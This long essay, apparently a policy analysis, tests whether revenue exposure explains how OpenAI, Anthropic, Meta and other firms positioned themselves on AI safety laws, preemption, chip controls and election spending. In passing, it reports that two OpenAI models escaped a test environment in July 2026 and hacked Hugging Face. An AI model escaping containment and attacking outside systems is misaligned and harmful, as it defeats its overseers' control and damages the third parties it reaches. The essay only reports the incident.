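OpenAI and Anthropic, the two AI specialists, were the only companies that had endorsed all three state laws by late 2026, although their revenue exposure predicts that they would have fought them hardest. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have far less at stake as a share of revenue, yet they opposed the laws, let trade associations oppose them, or asked Congress to override them.

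Three accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. The institute found no public stance in 2025. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it "has supported". The best evidence from the time is an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom from Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief of global affairs. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and was already working with the federal agency, so the proposal would have let it satisfy the state through its existing commitments. The letter never named the bill, but it was a request to weaken the law.

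### What each measure would cost

The six measures differ greatly in what they could cost a developer:

| Measure | Main duties apply to | Largest fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | Models that cost more than $100m to train | 10% of the cost of the training computation |
| SB 53 | Developers with a frontier model and over $500m in revenue | $1m |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | Developers that had spent over $100m on training | $10m |
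| RAISE Act, as signed | Developers with a frontier model and over $500m in revenue | $1m |
| SB 315 | Developers with a frontier model and over $500m in revenue | $1m |
| EU AI Act, which the code helps companies follow | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion training a model could have faced a $100 million fine, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. Meta's maximum fine under EU law would be about $6 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. Fines in the American laws that were enacted are too small to explain much opposition from a large company.

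The state laws spare most small developers. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose their heaviest duties only on companies above the revenue threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are about five to eight such companies. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. That group will grow, since analysts expect about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

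Because the cost of an audit is mostly fixed, it weighs most on a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. The Illinois audit requirement drew the industry's main objection. TechNet, the trade association, told senators in May 2026 that the state was asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). For now the audits only check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass by following a weak one.

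Developers of open models worried most about liability. SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care that its model, and many modified versions of it, did not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Meta could hardly have promised that for a Llama model that anyone could download and retrain. Before the final vote, California's State Assembly narrowed this duty by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying the model, but the original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications. SB 53 dropped the duty and requires roughly the same documents from open and closed developers.

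In April 2026, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois liability bill, SB 3444, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability when their models contributed to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A single $1 billion claim is a thousand times the maximum first fine under the state's audit law, so on exposure alone both companies should have backed the bill. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", although the bill would have protected Anthropic too. Legal experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, however, so opposing it carried little risk.

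### OpenAI's route from licensing to state laws

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. No bill required this. The same year, OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI bill, arguing that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for a particular use. OpenAI was therefore already supporting regulation in general while resisting specific text that would have bound it, in a year when its revenue was between $1 billion and $2 billion.

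OpenAI followed the same pattern on SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it supported some of the bill's aims but that national security risks belonged to the federal government. It also warned that the law could drive engineers and companies out of California. The letter contains no estimate of what compliance would cost OpenAI. Preferring federal rules was consistent with its request for a federal licence, but seven months after the letter it was asking the White House for a voluntary partnership and preemption of state laws. That is inconsistent with opposing state laws because it wanted strong federal ones. OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025, but the arrival of the Trump administration explains the timing of the change much better.

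Preemption then stalled because the Senate rejected the moratorium, and Trump's later order could direct lawsuits but not repeal state laws. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", a plan he called reverse federalism. OpenAI supported state laws as a substitute for the federal law it could not get. The state bills had also become easier to accept. Before signing the RAISE Act, New York's governor cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the act close to SB 53.

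OpenAI still sought preemption in June 2026, when it proposed a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption in far more detail than the testing methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest depended on. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 15 July, Lehane (2026) called such work "a productive step forward" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, and warned states against "policy creep" beyond the measures that California, New York and Illinois shared.

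In late August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, including bills on AI auditors and children's chatbots. He conceded that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and attributed the change to the recent jump in what models could do.

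OpenAI's revenue cannot have changed enough in eight weeks to explain this, but its reputation did change. In July two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. A model called Astra then reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Asking for compulsory monitoring could reassure officials and investors after such an incident, and it could also burden competitors. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties would create a "moat", because OpenAI had already built the systems and newer companies had not. OpenAI says its own safeguards caused "great cost and delays", so the request would make other developers bear costs that OpenAI already bore. Kimura added that the protections might also be necessary.

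### Anthropic asked for more as it grew

Anthropic at first did not support SB 1047 as written. It wanted to remove from the bill a new state agency that could write detailed safety rules and enforce them before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted many of its amendments. In August 2024, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). The company's revenue had not changed noticeably in the few weeks between the two positions, so the amendments explain the shift.

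Meeting some of Anthropic's remaining objections would have reduced costs for the company or its suppliers. It objected to the short deadline for reporting incidents, the breadth of whistleblower protections and a requirement that cloud companies check their customers. That requirement would have applied to Amazon and Google, which rent computing power to Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic supported the Illinois law, which requires reports within 72 hours, as SB 1047 did. This is weak evidence that cost mattered less to it by then, or that its 2024 objection to the deadline was never strong.

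Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company noted that the law would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed, so its extra cost was small. It also argued that, without a law, developers might cut back on safety disclosures to keep up with one another. A rule that binds everyone protects a company that already discloses a lot from competitors that disclose less. This is a form of raising rivals' costs, though Anthropic's rivals include OpenAI and Google, which had adopted similar practices.

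In its 2024 letter, Anthropic told Newsom that federal action might be best in theory but would probably come too late. It gave the same reason for the endorsement a year later, and in between Amodei opposed the moratorium. The Future of Life Institute overlooked the letter when it cited Anthropic's statement that federal rules would be better as a reason to treat the endorsement as a departure from the company's support for state regulation. Anthropic took longer to reach a position on the RAISE Act. Its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill in June 2025 for fines that could hurt smaller companies, when the company had no official position.

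The larger shift came in June 2026, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that government should be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Anthropic had tried to remove this kind of enforcement before harm from SB 1047. But its 2024 letter had also said that prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and Amodei made his proposal 22 months later. A company would be expected to act this way if it sincerely believed the reasons it gave in advance, and Amodei also cited a specific cause, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

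Revenue exposure only partly explains Anthropic's path. The company earned less than $1 billion in 2024 and roughly $5 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 it announced revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion. If audits and safety staff cost $20 million a year, as in the invented companies earlier, they would take 0.4 per cent of $5 billion but only 0.14 per cent of $14 billion, so growth makes rules that require them easier to support. Growth makes a power to block releases harder to support, because a large company loses more than a small one when a model is blocked. Anthropic asked for such a power when its sales were growing fastest.

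Amodei's proposal also has a more self-interested reading. It would cost Anthropic money compared with no regulation, but a statute with fixed criteria might cost the company less than improvised interventions like the June 2026 export controls on its models. Amodei asked that any blocking power include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

### Meta and open models

Meta has changed its position least. In 2024 it wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. In New York it relied on others to oppose the RAISE Act, including Tech:NYC, a trade group it had co-founded, and the AI Alliance, which promotes open models. In Europe it sought exemptions for open models in 2022 and 2023. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU code, citing legal uncertainty and duties that it said went beyond the AI Act. It was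 the only one of the seven companies to reject the code outright.

Meta's open models explain much of its position, particularly its opposition to SB 1047. They also explain why it softened when the open-model duty disappeared, even though its share of revenue from models stayed tiny throughout. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

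A better test came in April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. If open models were the only reason for Meta's resistance, it should have faded as the company began to close its best models. Instead, Meta kept funding election committees that oppose state regulation of AI, and in July it signed the industry letter defending open weights. The test is imperfect because Meta still publishes other models. But state legislatures also write laws on children's safety, privacy and chatbots, which could affect Meta's advertising business, so its interest in overriding or deterring state laws probably extends well beyond frontier safety.

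The table sets the main shifts in the three companies' positions beside their revenue and the events that preceded them.

| Shift | Company's revenue | What had changed | What the timing fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: from licensing (2023) to opposing SB 1047 (2024) | $1–2bn, then $3.7bn | A general idea became a bill with liability | Bill text |
| OpenAI: to voluntary federal rules and preemption (Mar 2025) | $3.7bn, then $13bn | A new administration | Politics |
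| OpenAI: to supporting state laws (Dec 2025 to July 2026) | $13bn in 2025 | Preemption stalled and maximum fines fell | Politics and bill text |
| OpenAI: to asking for stricter laws (Aug to Sept 2026) | Little change in eight weeks | The Hugging Face incident and Astra | Events at the company |
| Anthropic: to cautious support for SB 1047 (Aug 2024) | Little change in weeks | Amendments | Bill text |
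| Anthropic: from disclosure to blocking releases (June 2026) | Under $1bn in 2024, $14bn a year by Feb 2026 | More capable models | Reasons given in 2024 |
| Meta: from opposing SB 1047 to welcoming SB 53 (Sept 2025) | $165bn, then $201bn | No duty for modified open models | Bill text |

None of these shifts closely follows a change in revenue exposure. The text of the bill explains more of them than any other cause, but this is partly a revenue explanation, because a law with smaller fines and no liability for modified models puts less money at risk. A company that softens its position in response is behaving as exposure predicts, even if its income hasn't changed.

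### Election money

Companies and their executives have spent far more on elections than on lobbying over the same laws. Leading the Future, the committee that opposes strict state regulation, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contributed personally, so his donations don't commit the company, although they are in tension with its support for state laws. The committee chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. The committee's choice of targets is better evidence of its aims than election results, which other groups and issues also influence.

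Starting in 2025, Meta set up its own political committees, first one for California and one for races in other states. By early 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million, with a focus on state candidates that fits its interest in state legislatures. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is on the other side of the debate over AI laws.

Anthropic gave about $4,000 for every $1 million of its 2025 revenue, while Meta planned to spend about $320. Anthropic's gift was more than six times what it spent on federal lobbying that year, and Meta's planned spending was about two and a half times its own lobbying total. Meta, the least exposed company, planned to spend the most money, but Anthropic, the most exposed, gave a larger share of its revenue and did so in support of the laws that would regulate it.

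Neither side clearly won the 2026 elections. In the March primaries in Illinois, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a committee with money from Public First Action supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly held off a challenger. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but this does not show whether Leading the Future or Anthropic's side did better, because both networks supported Democrats and Republicans and concentrated on primaries, where a few million dollars have more effect. What the candidates say about AI in office will be a better measure of each side's success than how many of them won.

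### The call for a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Within a week, the heads of three competing developers had supported slowing down. A wish to align with those in power does not explain their support, because the president's advisers did not want a new regulator.

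Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into a proposed law on 30 November. The law would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their laboratories, and would let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor, to slow AI self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted two measures at once, a 14-day version of the wait and a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

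David Sacks, who had led AI policy in the White House and still advised Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had been developing this argument since September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that laboratories worried about speed could slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline them instead of government approval. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". In October he criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written, objecting that it covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

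His best point is about the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one in the state laws. An Nvidia H100 working at about 40 per cent of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs around $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, compared with $140 million for 10²⁶ operations. If the bill has no revenue floor like the $500 million in the state laws, it would impose fixed costs on companies much smaller than Anthropic, and on more of them as computing gets cheaper.

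The rest of the plan is harder to describe as capture:

| Proposed rule | Who would bear most of the cost | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A 10²⁵ threshold without a revenue floor | Smaller developers | Staff and testing cost about the same at any size |
| Outside testing and resident evaluators | Developers just above the threshold | The cost is a larger share of their income |
| Power to block training or release | The developers with the strongest models | Regulators would look first at the most capable systems |
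| A 60 to 90-day wait before a model helps build the next | Developers that rely most on AI for their own research | Others would lose little by waiting |

Anthropic belongs in both of the last two rows, since it has some of the strongest models and uses them heavily in its own research. The wait's effect on a leading developer would depend on which models it covers. Suppose one developer is 120 days ahead of another. If every developer must wait 90 days when its model reaches a given level of capability, both lose 90 days and the lead stays at 120. If the wait applies only to a model much stronger than any already on the market, the leader waits and the follower does not, so the lead shrinks to 30 days.

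Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants in law, and critics can fairly ask why it doesn't impose the longer wait on itself. Amodei would answer that a company waiting alone loses ground to competitors that don't, which is also his argument for legislation. The six-week training delay is a larger sacrifice, yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected the plan to cost the company much.

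Karpf and Sacks object from opposite directions. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition while preparing to sell shares and telling investors that it could address a $30 trillion market. He concludes that governments should take Amodei's warnings seriously and therefore stop relying on people like Amodei. Sacks also has a financial interest. He co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in startups, and startups would gain from the higher threshold he wants. Liability, the remedy he prefers, could cost frontier developers far more than audits if a disaster happened. OpenAI had tried to limit that liability in Illinois five months earlier, and Anthropic had rejected the protection.

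## Testing exposure against other explanations

An analyst who looks hard enough can find an interest behind almost any position, including Sacks's and Anthropic's, so finding one afterwards proves little. A fair test requires specifying in advance which positions would count against the revenue explanation, then checking how easily chance or another cause could produce the same record. Only about a dozen companies have taken clear positions on chip controls and safety laws, too few for the statistical models that researchers fit to thousands of firms, but a simpler test works with eight.

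### An exact test by hand

In 1935 the statistician Ronald Fisher described an experiment with eight cups of tea. A colleague had said she could taste whether the milk went in before the tea. Fisher proposed preparing four cups each way, serving them in random order and asking her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone guessing would get all four right 1 time in 70.

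Companies can take the place of the cups. Suppose four of eight companies have revenue at stake in a rule and all four oppose it, while the other four have nothing at stake and all support it. If exposure made no difference, the four opponents could be any four of the eight, and every combination would be equally likely. The number of combinations is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

and only one of them consists of the four exposed companies. Chance alone therefore gives this split 1 time in 70, a probability of 0.014.

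Now suppose two companies change sides, one from each group, so that three exposed companies and one unexposed company oppose the rule. There are four ways to pick the three exposed companies and four ways to pick the unexposed one, which makes 16 combinations. Adding the perfect split gives 17 in 70, so chance would produce a result at least as favourable to the claim with probability 0.24.

Researchers often treat a probability below 0.05 as evidence against chance. With four exposed companies out of eight, the result falls below 0.05 only if all four exposed companies oppose the rule and the other four support it. If one exposed company supports the rule, the probability that all three opponents would be exposed companies by chance alone is 4 in 56 (0.07). Even if each company had a 90 per cent chance of taking the position its revenue predicts, all eight would do so only 43 per cent of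 the time, so the test would usually miss a real effect. A high probability therefore leaves the claim unproven but does not refute it.

Adding four companies makes the test much stronger. With six exposed and six unexposed companies and one exception in each group, the probability of a match at least that close by chance is 37 in 924 (0.04). The balance between the groups also matters. If a rule threatens only one of eight companies, even a perfect match has a 1 in 8 probability of arising by chance, so a comparison across companies can't show that revenue drove that company's opposition.

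### The test applied to AI companies

The table shows the test for four questions. On chip limits, Nvidia and AMD are exposed, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are not. On safety laws, the AI specialists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are more exposed than Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company with no known statement counts as not having taken the side in question.

| Question | More exposed companies | Less exposed companies | Chance of a result at least this good for the revenue claim |
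|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes tighter limits on AI chip sales to China | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 1 in 28 (0.04) |
| Takes either side on those limits | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 15 in 28 (0.54) |
| Opposed SB 1047 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 34 in 35 (0.97) |
| Supports federal preemption of state AI laws | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 21 in 21 (1.00) |

Opposition to chip limits only narrowly meets the 0.05 threshold. Intel joined the 2023 campaign against tighter limits, although the limits covered little of what it sold in China. Adding Intel as an unexposed opponent raises the probability to 7 in 84 (0.08). Counting it as exposed, which an analyst could do if they think Intel was protecting its ordinary processors from the next rule, lowers the probability to 1 in 84 (0.01). If Nvidia and AMD count as one company because their interests are so alike, the probability is 1 in 7 (0.14).

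Exposure does not predict which companies speak up, since four of the six unexposed companies took a side on chip limits.

The pattern reverses on safety laws, where the specialists opposed regulation less often than the diversified companies did. By late 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic, both specialists, had endorsed all three state laws. Two companies picked at random from the group would both be specialists 3 times in 21 (0.14), so the reversal could be a coincidence.

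If exposure never mattered, four independent tests would have up to a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. One such result out of four is therefore modest support for the claim that companies' positions follow their exposure.

### What a low probability leaves open

Fisher's test relied on shuffling the cups at random. Nobody assigns companies to markets at random, so a low probability makes coincidence unlikely but does not show that revenue caused the positions.

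A rule can change a company's revenue exposure, so the test should use figures from before anyone proposed the rule. An analyst who used figures from after the H20 halt would find no exposed chipmaker. Lam Research would look more exposed in figures from after the 2022 controls than it was before them, because of Chinese stockpiling.

The same beliefs can also shape both where a company sells and which regulations it supports. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its lack of exposure there is partly its own decision. If its founders distrusted the Chinese government from the start, that distrust could explain both the missing revenue and the support for chip controls. An executive who believes in open trade might likewise build a large Chinese business and oppose controls. Positions would then match revenue even though revenue had no influence on them. The best check is to look at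 what the founders said before the company had any revenue to protect.

Counting several positions from one company as separate evidence makes a result look far stronger than it is. Suppose each of the eight companies takes a position on four rules, and every position matches the company's exposure. Treating the 32 positions as independent would put the probability of this split arising by chance at about 1 in 600 million. But if each company applied one general attitude to all four rules, there are only eight independent observations. The correct method keeps each company's positions together and shuffles the exposure labels between whole companies, which brings the probability back to 1 in 70.

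Blind coding matters even more in a small sample. With eight companies, reading one vague sentence as opposition can move the result from 0.07 to 0.014. The analyst can also recalculate the result under every reasonable coding of the doubtful cases and publish the range, as with Intel.

### Before and after a sudden rule

Comparing a company with its own past is better than comparing it with other companies, because its founders, products and general outlook mostly stay the same. Its position can still change for reasons that affect the whole industry, such as an election. Difference in differences accounts for this by measuring the change in position at a company whose revenue exposure changed, then subtracting the change over the same period at a company whose exposure did not.

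The H20 halt of April 2025 was sudden enough to use as a test of how exposure affects lobbying spending. Nvidia's spending rose by $4.33 million between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had no H20 sales to lose, and its spending rose by about $1.2 million, so the estimated effect of the halt is the difference, $3.1 million. The estimate is about $2.5 million with Alphabet as the comparison and about $4.5 million with Microsoft, whose spending fell slightly.

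All three estimates assume that, without the halt, Nvidia's spending would have changed as the other company's did. That assumption fails because Nvidia's spending had already jumped before the halt. Annual totals don't show this jump, so the comparison should use quarterly figures from several periods before the rule.

When only one company is affected, the simplest way to estimate how likely its result is by chance is to rank it against comparison companies. Nvidia's spending grew nearly eightfold, the largest proportional rise of the four companies. If the halt had no effect and each company was equally likely to rank first, Nvidia would do so 1 time in 4. An analyst needs at least 19 comparison companies for a first-place rank to give a p-value of 0.05.

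The comparison company also has to be unaffected by other events that could change its position. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI looked like a good comparison for any later change in Anthropic's view of regulation. But in July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI began asking for stricter laws. Subtracting OpenAI's change from Anthropic's would mix the effects of the controls with those of the incident.

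American electricity offers a clearer before-and-after case. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) describes how Colorado voters approved a renewable energy requirement in 2004 over the opposition of local utilities, including Xcel Energy, the state's largest. Xcel then found that the rule was much harder on its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, and it gained market share. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter requirement. Xcel changed its position after learning from the rule how exposed it was, as an interest-based explanation predicts. Comparing Xcel with a similar utility in a state without the requirement would strengthen the case by showing that Xcel was not just following a national trend.

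### Placebo questions

A placebo test is a check of a company's position on issues where it has nothing at stake. If the companies that oppose chip controls also oppose rules that cannot affect their income, a general dislike of regulation explains both positions.

Nvidia's lobbying fits the revenue explanation in one placebo test. Its reports up to March 2026 left out the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking tools, which a company opposed to export controls on principle would also have had reason to fight. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon fit the explanation less well, because they sought preemption with little AI revenue at risk. But preemption is not a true placebo for Meta, since other state laws could affect its advertising. Large companies with many businesses have something at stake in most technology laws, so clean placebo tests are hard to find.

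### Larger studies from other industries

Studies of trade and climate policy cover enough companies for ordinary statistics. The largest, In Song Kim's *Political Cleavages within Industry* (2017), used all 838,588 lobbying reports then on file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act to identify which listed American manufacturers lobbied on trade. Kim found that much of the variation in US tariffs occurs within industries, so two companies in the same industry can want opposite trade policies. Productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially when their products had no close substitutes. An exporter whose product has close substitutes shares the benefit of a tariff cut with its competitors and may leave the lobbying to them, while the maker of a distinctive product keeps more of the benefit. That may help explain why Nvidia, whose chips are hard to replace, campaigns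 so visibly under its own name.

Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2015), in *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, studied lobbying by American power companies during the 2009–2010 Congress, which considered several climate bills. The main one, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The researchers matched lobbying reports to the fuels each utility burned, so they could predict which utilities would gain or lose without relying on what the companies said. Of 1,655 utilities, 4.9 per cent lobbied on Waxman-Markey.

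The expected winners, which generated power from renewables or natural gas, were much more likely to lobby individually than the coal users who stood to lose. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that one standard deviation more renewable generation roughly doubles the chance of lobbying, from 5 to 10 per cent, for a utility with an average chance to begin with. The same increase in gas generation has a similar effect, while more coal generation makes almost no difference once the model accounts for other fuels.

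Coal users worked through trade associations to stop the bill, while the winners lobbied under their own names for provisions that would benefit them. An analyst who counted only each company's own filings would have concluded that coal users didn't care. The same mistake is easy to make with Google and Meta, which made no public statement on New York's RAISE Act while their trade associations opposed it.

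Kennard's study bears most directly on AI companies because it separates a company's own costs from its competitors' costs. It starts from a model of two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. If A stands for the size of the market, each firm earns

profit = (A + competitor's cost − 2 × own cost)² ÷ 9

where the costs are what the rule adds to each unit. Regulation raises a firm's profit only if it costs the competitor more than twice as much as it costs the firm itself. Take A = 100. Without the rule each firm earns 1,111. If the rule adds 2 to a firm's own cost and 6 to its competitor's, the firm earns 1,156 and should support the rule. If it adds 2 and 3, the firm earns 1,089 and should oppose it, even though its competitor suffers more.

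Raising rivals' costs is a much better explanation of Anthropic's position on chips than of its support for SB 53. A ban on chip sales to China adds nothing to Anthropic's costs, so it gains from any burden on Chinese competitors. Safety laws cost Anthropic money, and under the model it would profit from them only if they cost its competitors more than twice as much. That is unlikely for a law like SB 53, because OpenAI and Google already followed similar practices.

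Kennard tested the idea on the Waxman-Markey climate bill with data on 8,216 listed companies in 276 industries, although missing figures reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 companies. A company counted as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard used two measures of competitors' costs: the share of competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal power, and the share in areas with coal reserves. An increase of one standard deviation from the average in either measure raised the probability of supportive lobbying by about 70 per cent over the base rate. A company's own location in a high-cost area had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

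Alcoa, an aluminium producer with long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported the bill. Noranda, another aluminium producer, depended on coal power for its one smelter and threatened to move to Mexico. Kennard calls the statistical estimates "purely correlational", and a company's location is only a rough guide to its costs. Still, a study that measured only each company's own exposure would have found almost nothing, and most accusations against AI companies rely on that measure.

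Kennard also used share prices to estimate exposure. The method predicts each company's share price from its usual relation to the market and treats any difference from the actual price after a bill passes as investors' judgement of the bill's effect. After the House passed Waxman-Markey, the average effect on manufacturers was negative, but many industries included a few companies whose shares rose. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode combined similar forecasts of each company's gains or losses with its lobbying spending on the same bill. According to a summary by emLab, an environmental research group, the companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, and lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. If AI policy works the same way, opponents of a rule will have more influence than supporters who spend as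 much.

Rules erase the sales an analyst wants to count, but share prices avoid this problem because they also reflect the future sales investors expect. Estimating a rule's effect from share prices requires a period without other major news, which Nvidia did not have in November 2026. Within two weeks, Huang resigned, the remote-access rule took effect and Huang returned, so no estimate from those days could isolate the rule's effect.

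Competitors that do not exist yet are harder to include in these studies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that leading developers may lobby to keep new companies out. Models are expensive to train and cheap to run, so the market already favours a few large companies. The federal bill that Sacks attacked fits this explanation better than the state laws, which mostly spare small developers. Brookings, which published the paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but the warning goes against those donors' interests, so their funding is unlikely to explain it.

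### What a costly position can prove

When a company's beliefs and financial interests favor the same position, statistics can't determine which one explains it. We can separate the two by looking at positions that cost the company money, and a rough calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to believe what it says or to be following only its commercial interest. If a position costs nothing, a sincere company might take it 90 per cent of the time and a commercial one 80 per cent. Seeing the company take it raises the chance that it is sincere from 50 to only 53 per cent. If the position is expensive, the figures might be 80 and 20 per cent, and the chance of sincerity rises to 80 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show that a position is more informative when the two kinds of company differ more in how likely they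 are to take it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic took the most expensive position in the record when it refused to lift two limits on military use of its models. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later demanded access to the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, and the negotiations failed.

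On 27 February 2026, President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position and promised to sue. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon was announced at about the same time.

It was unclear at first how much Anthropic stood to lose. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's wording, taken literally, would have made Nvidia stop selling chips to Anthropic, because Nvidia does business with the military. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. He also offered the military the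 models at nominal cost while it found a replacement, and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

The company then sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work.

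The dispute had not ended by late 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

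Under most of the rival explanations, Anthropic would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Its revenue gave it a reason to keep the contract, and deferring to those in power would have meant giving the administration what it wanted. A strategy of raising rivals' costs doesn't explain the refusal either, since refusing put no burden on competitors and left more military business for OpenAI. Sincere belief could explain it, as could a hope that refusing would benefit Anthropic in other ways.

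### Could the refusal pay for itself?

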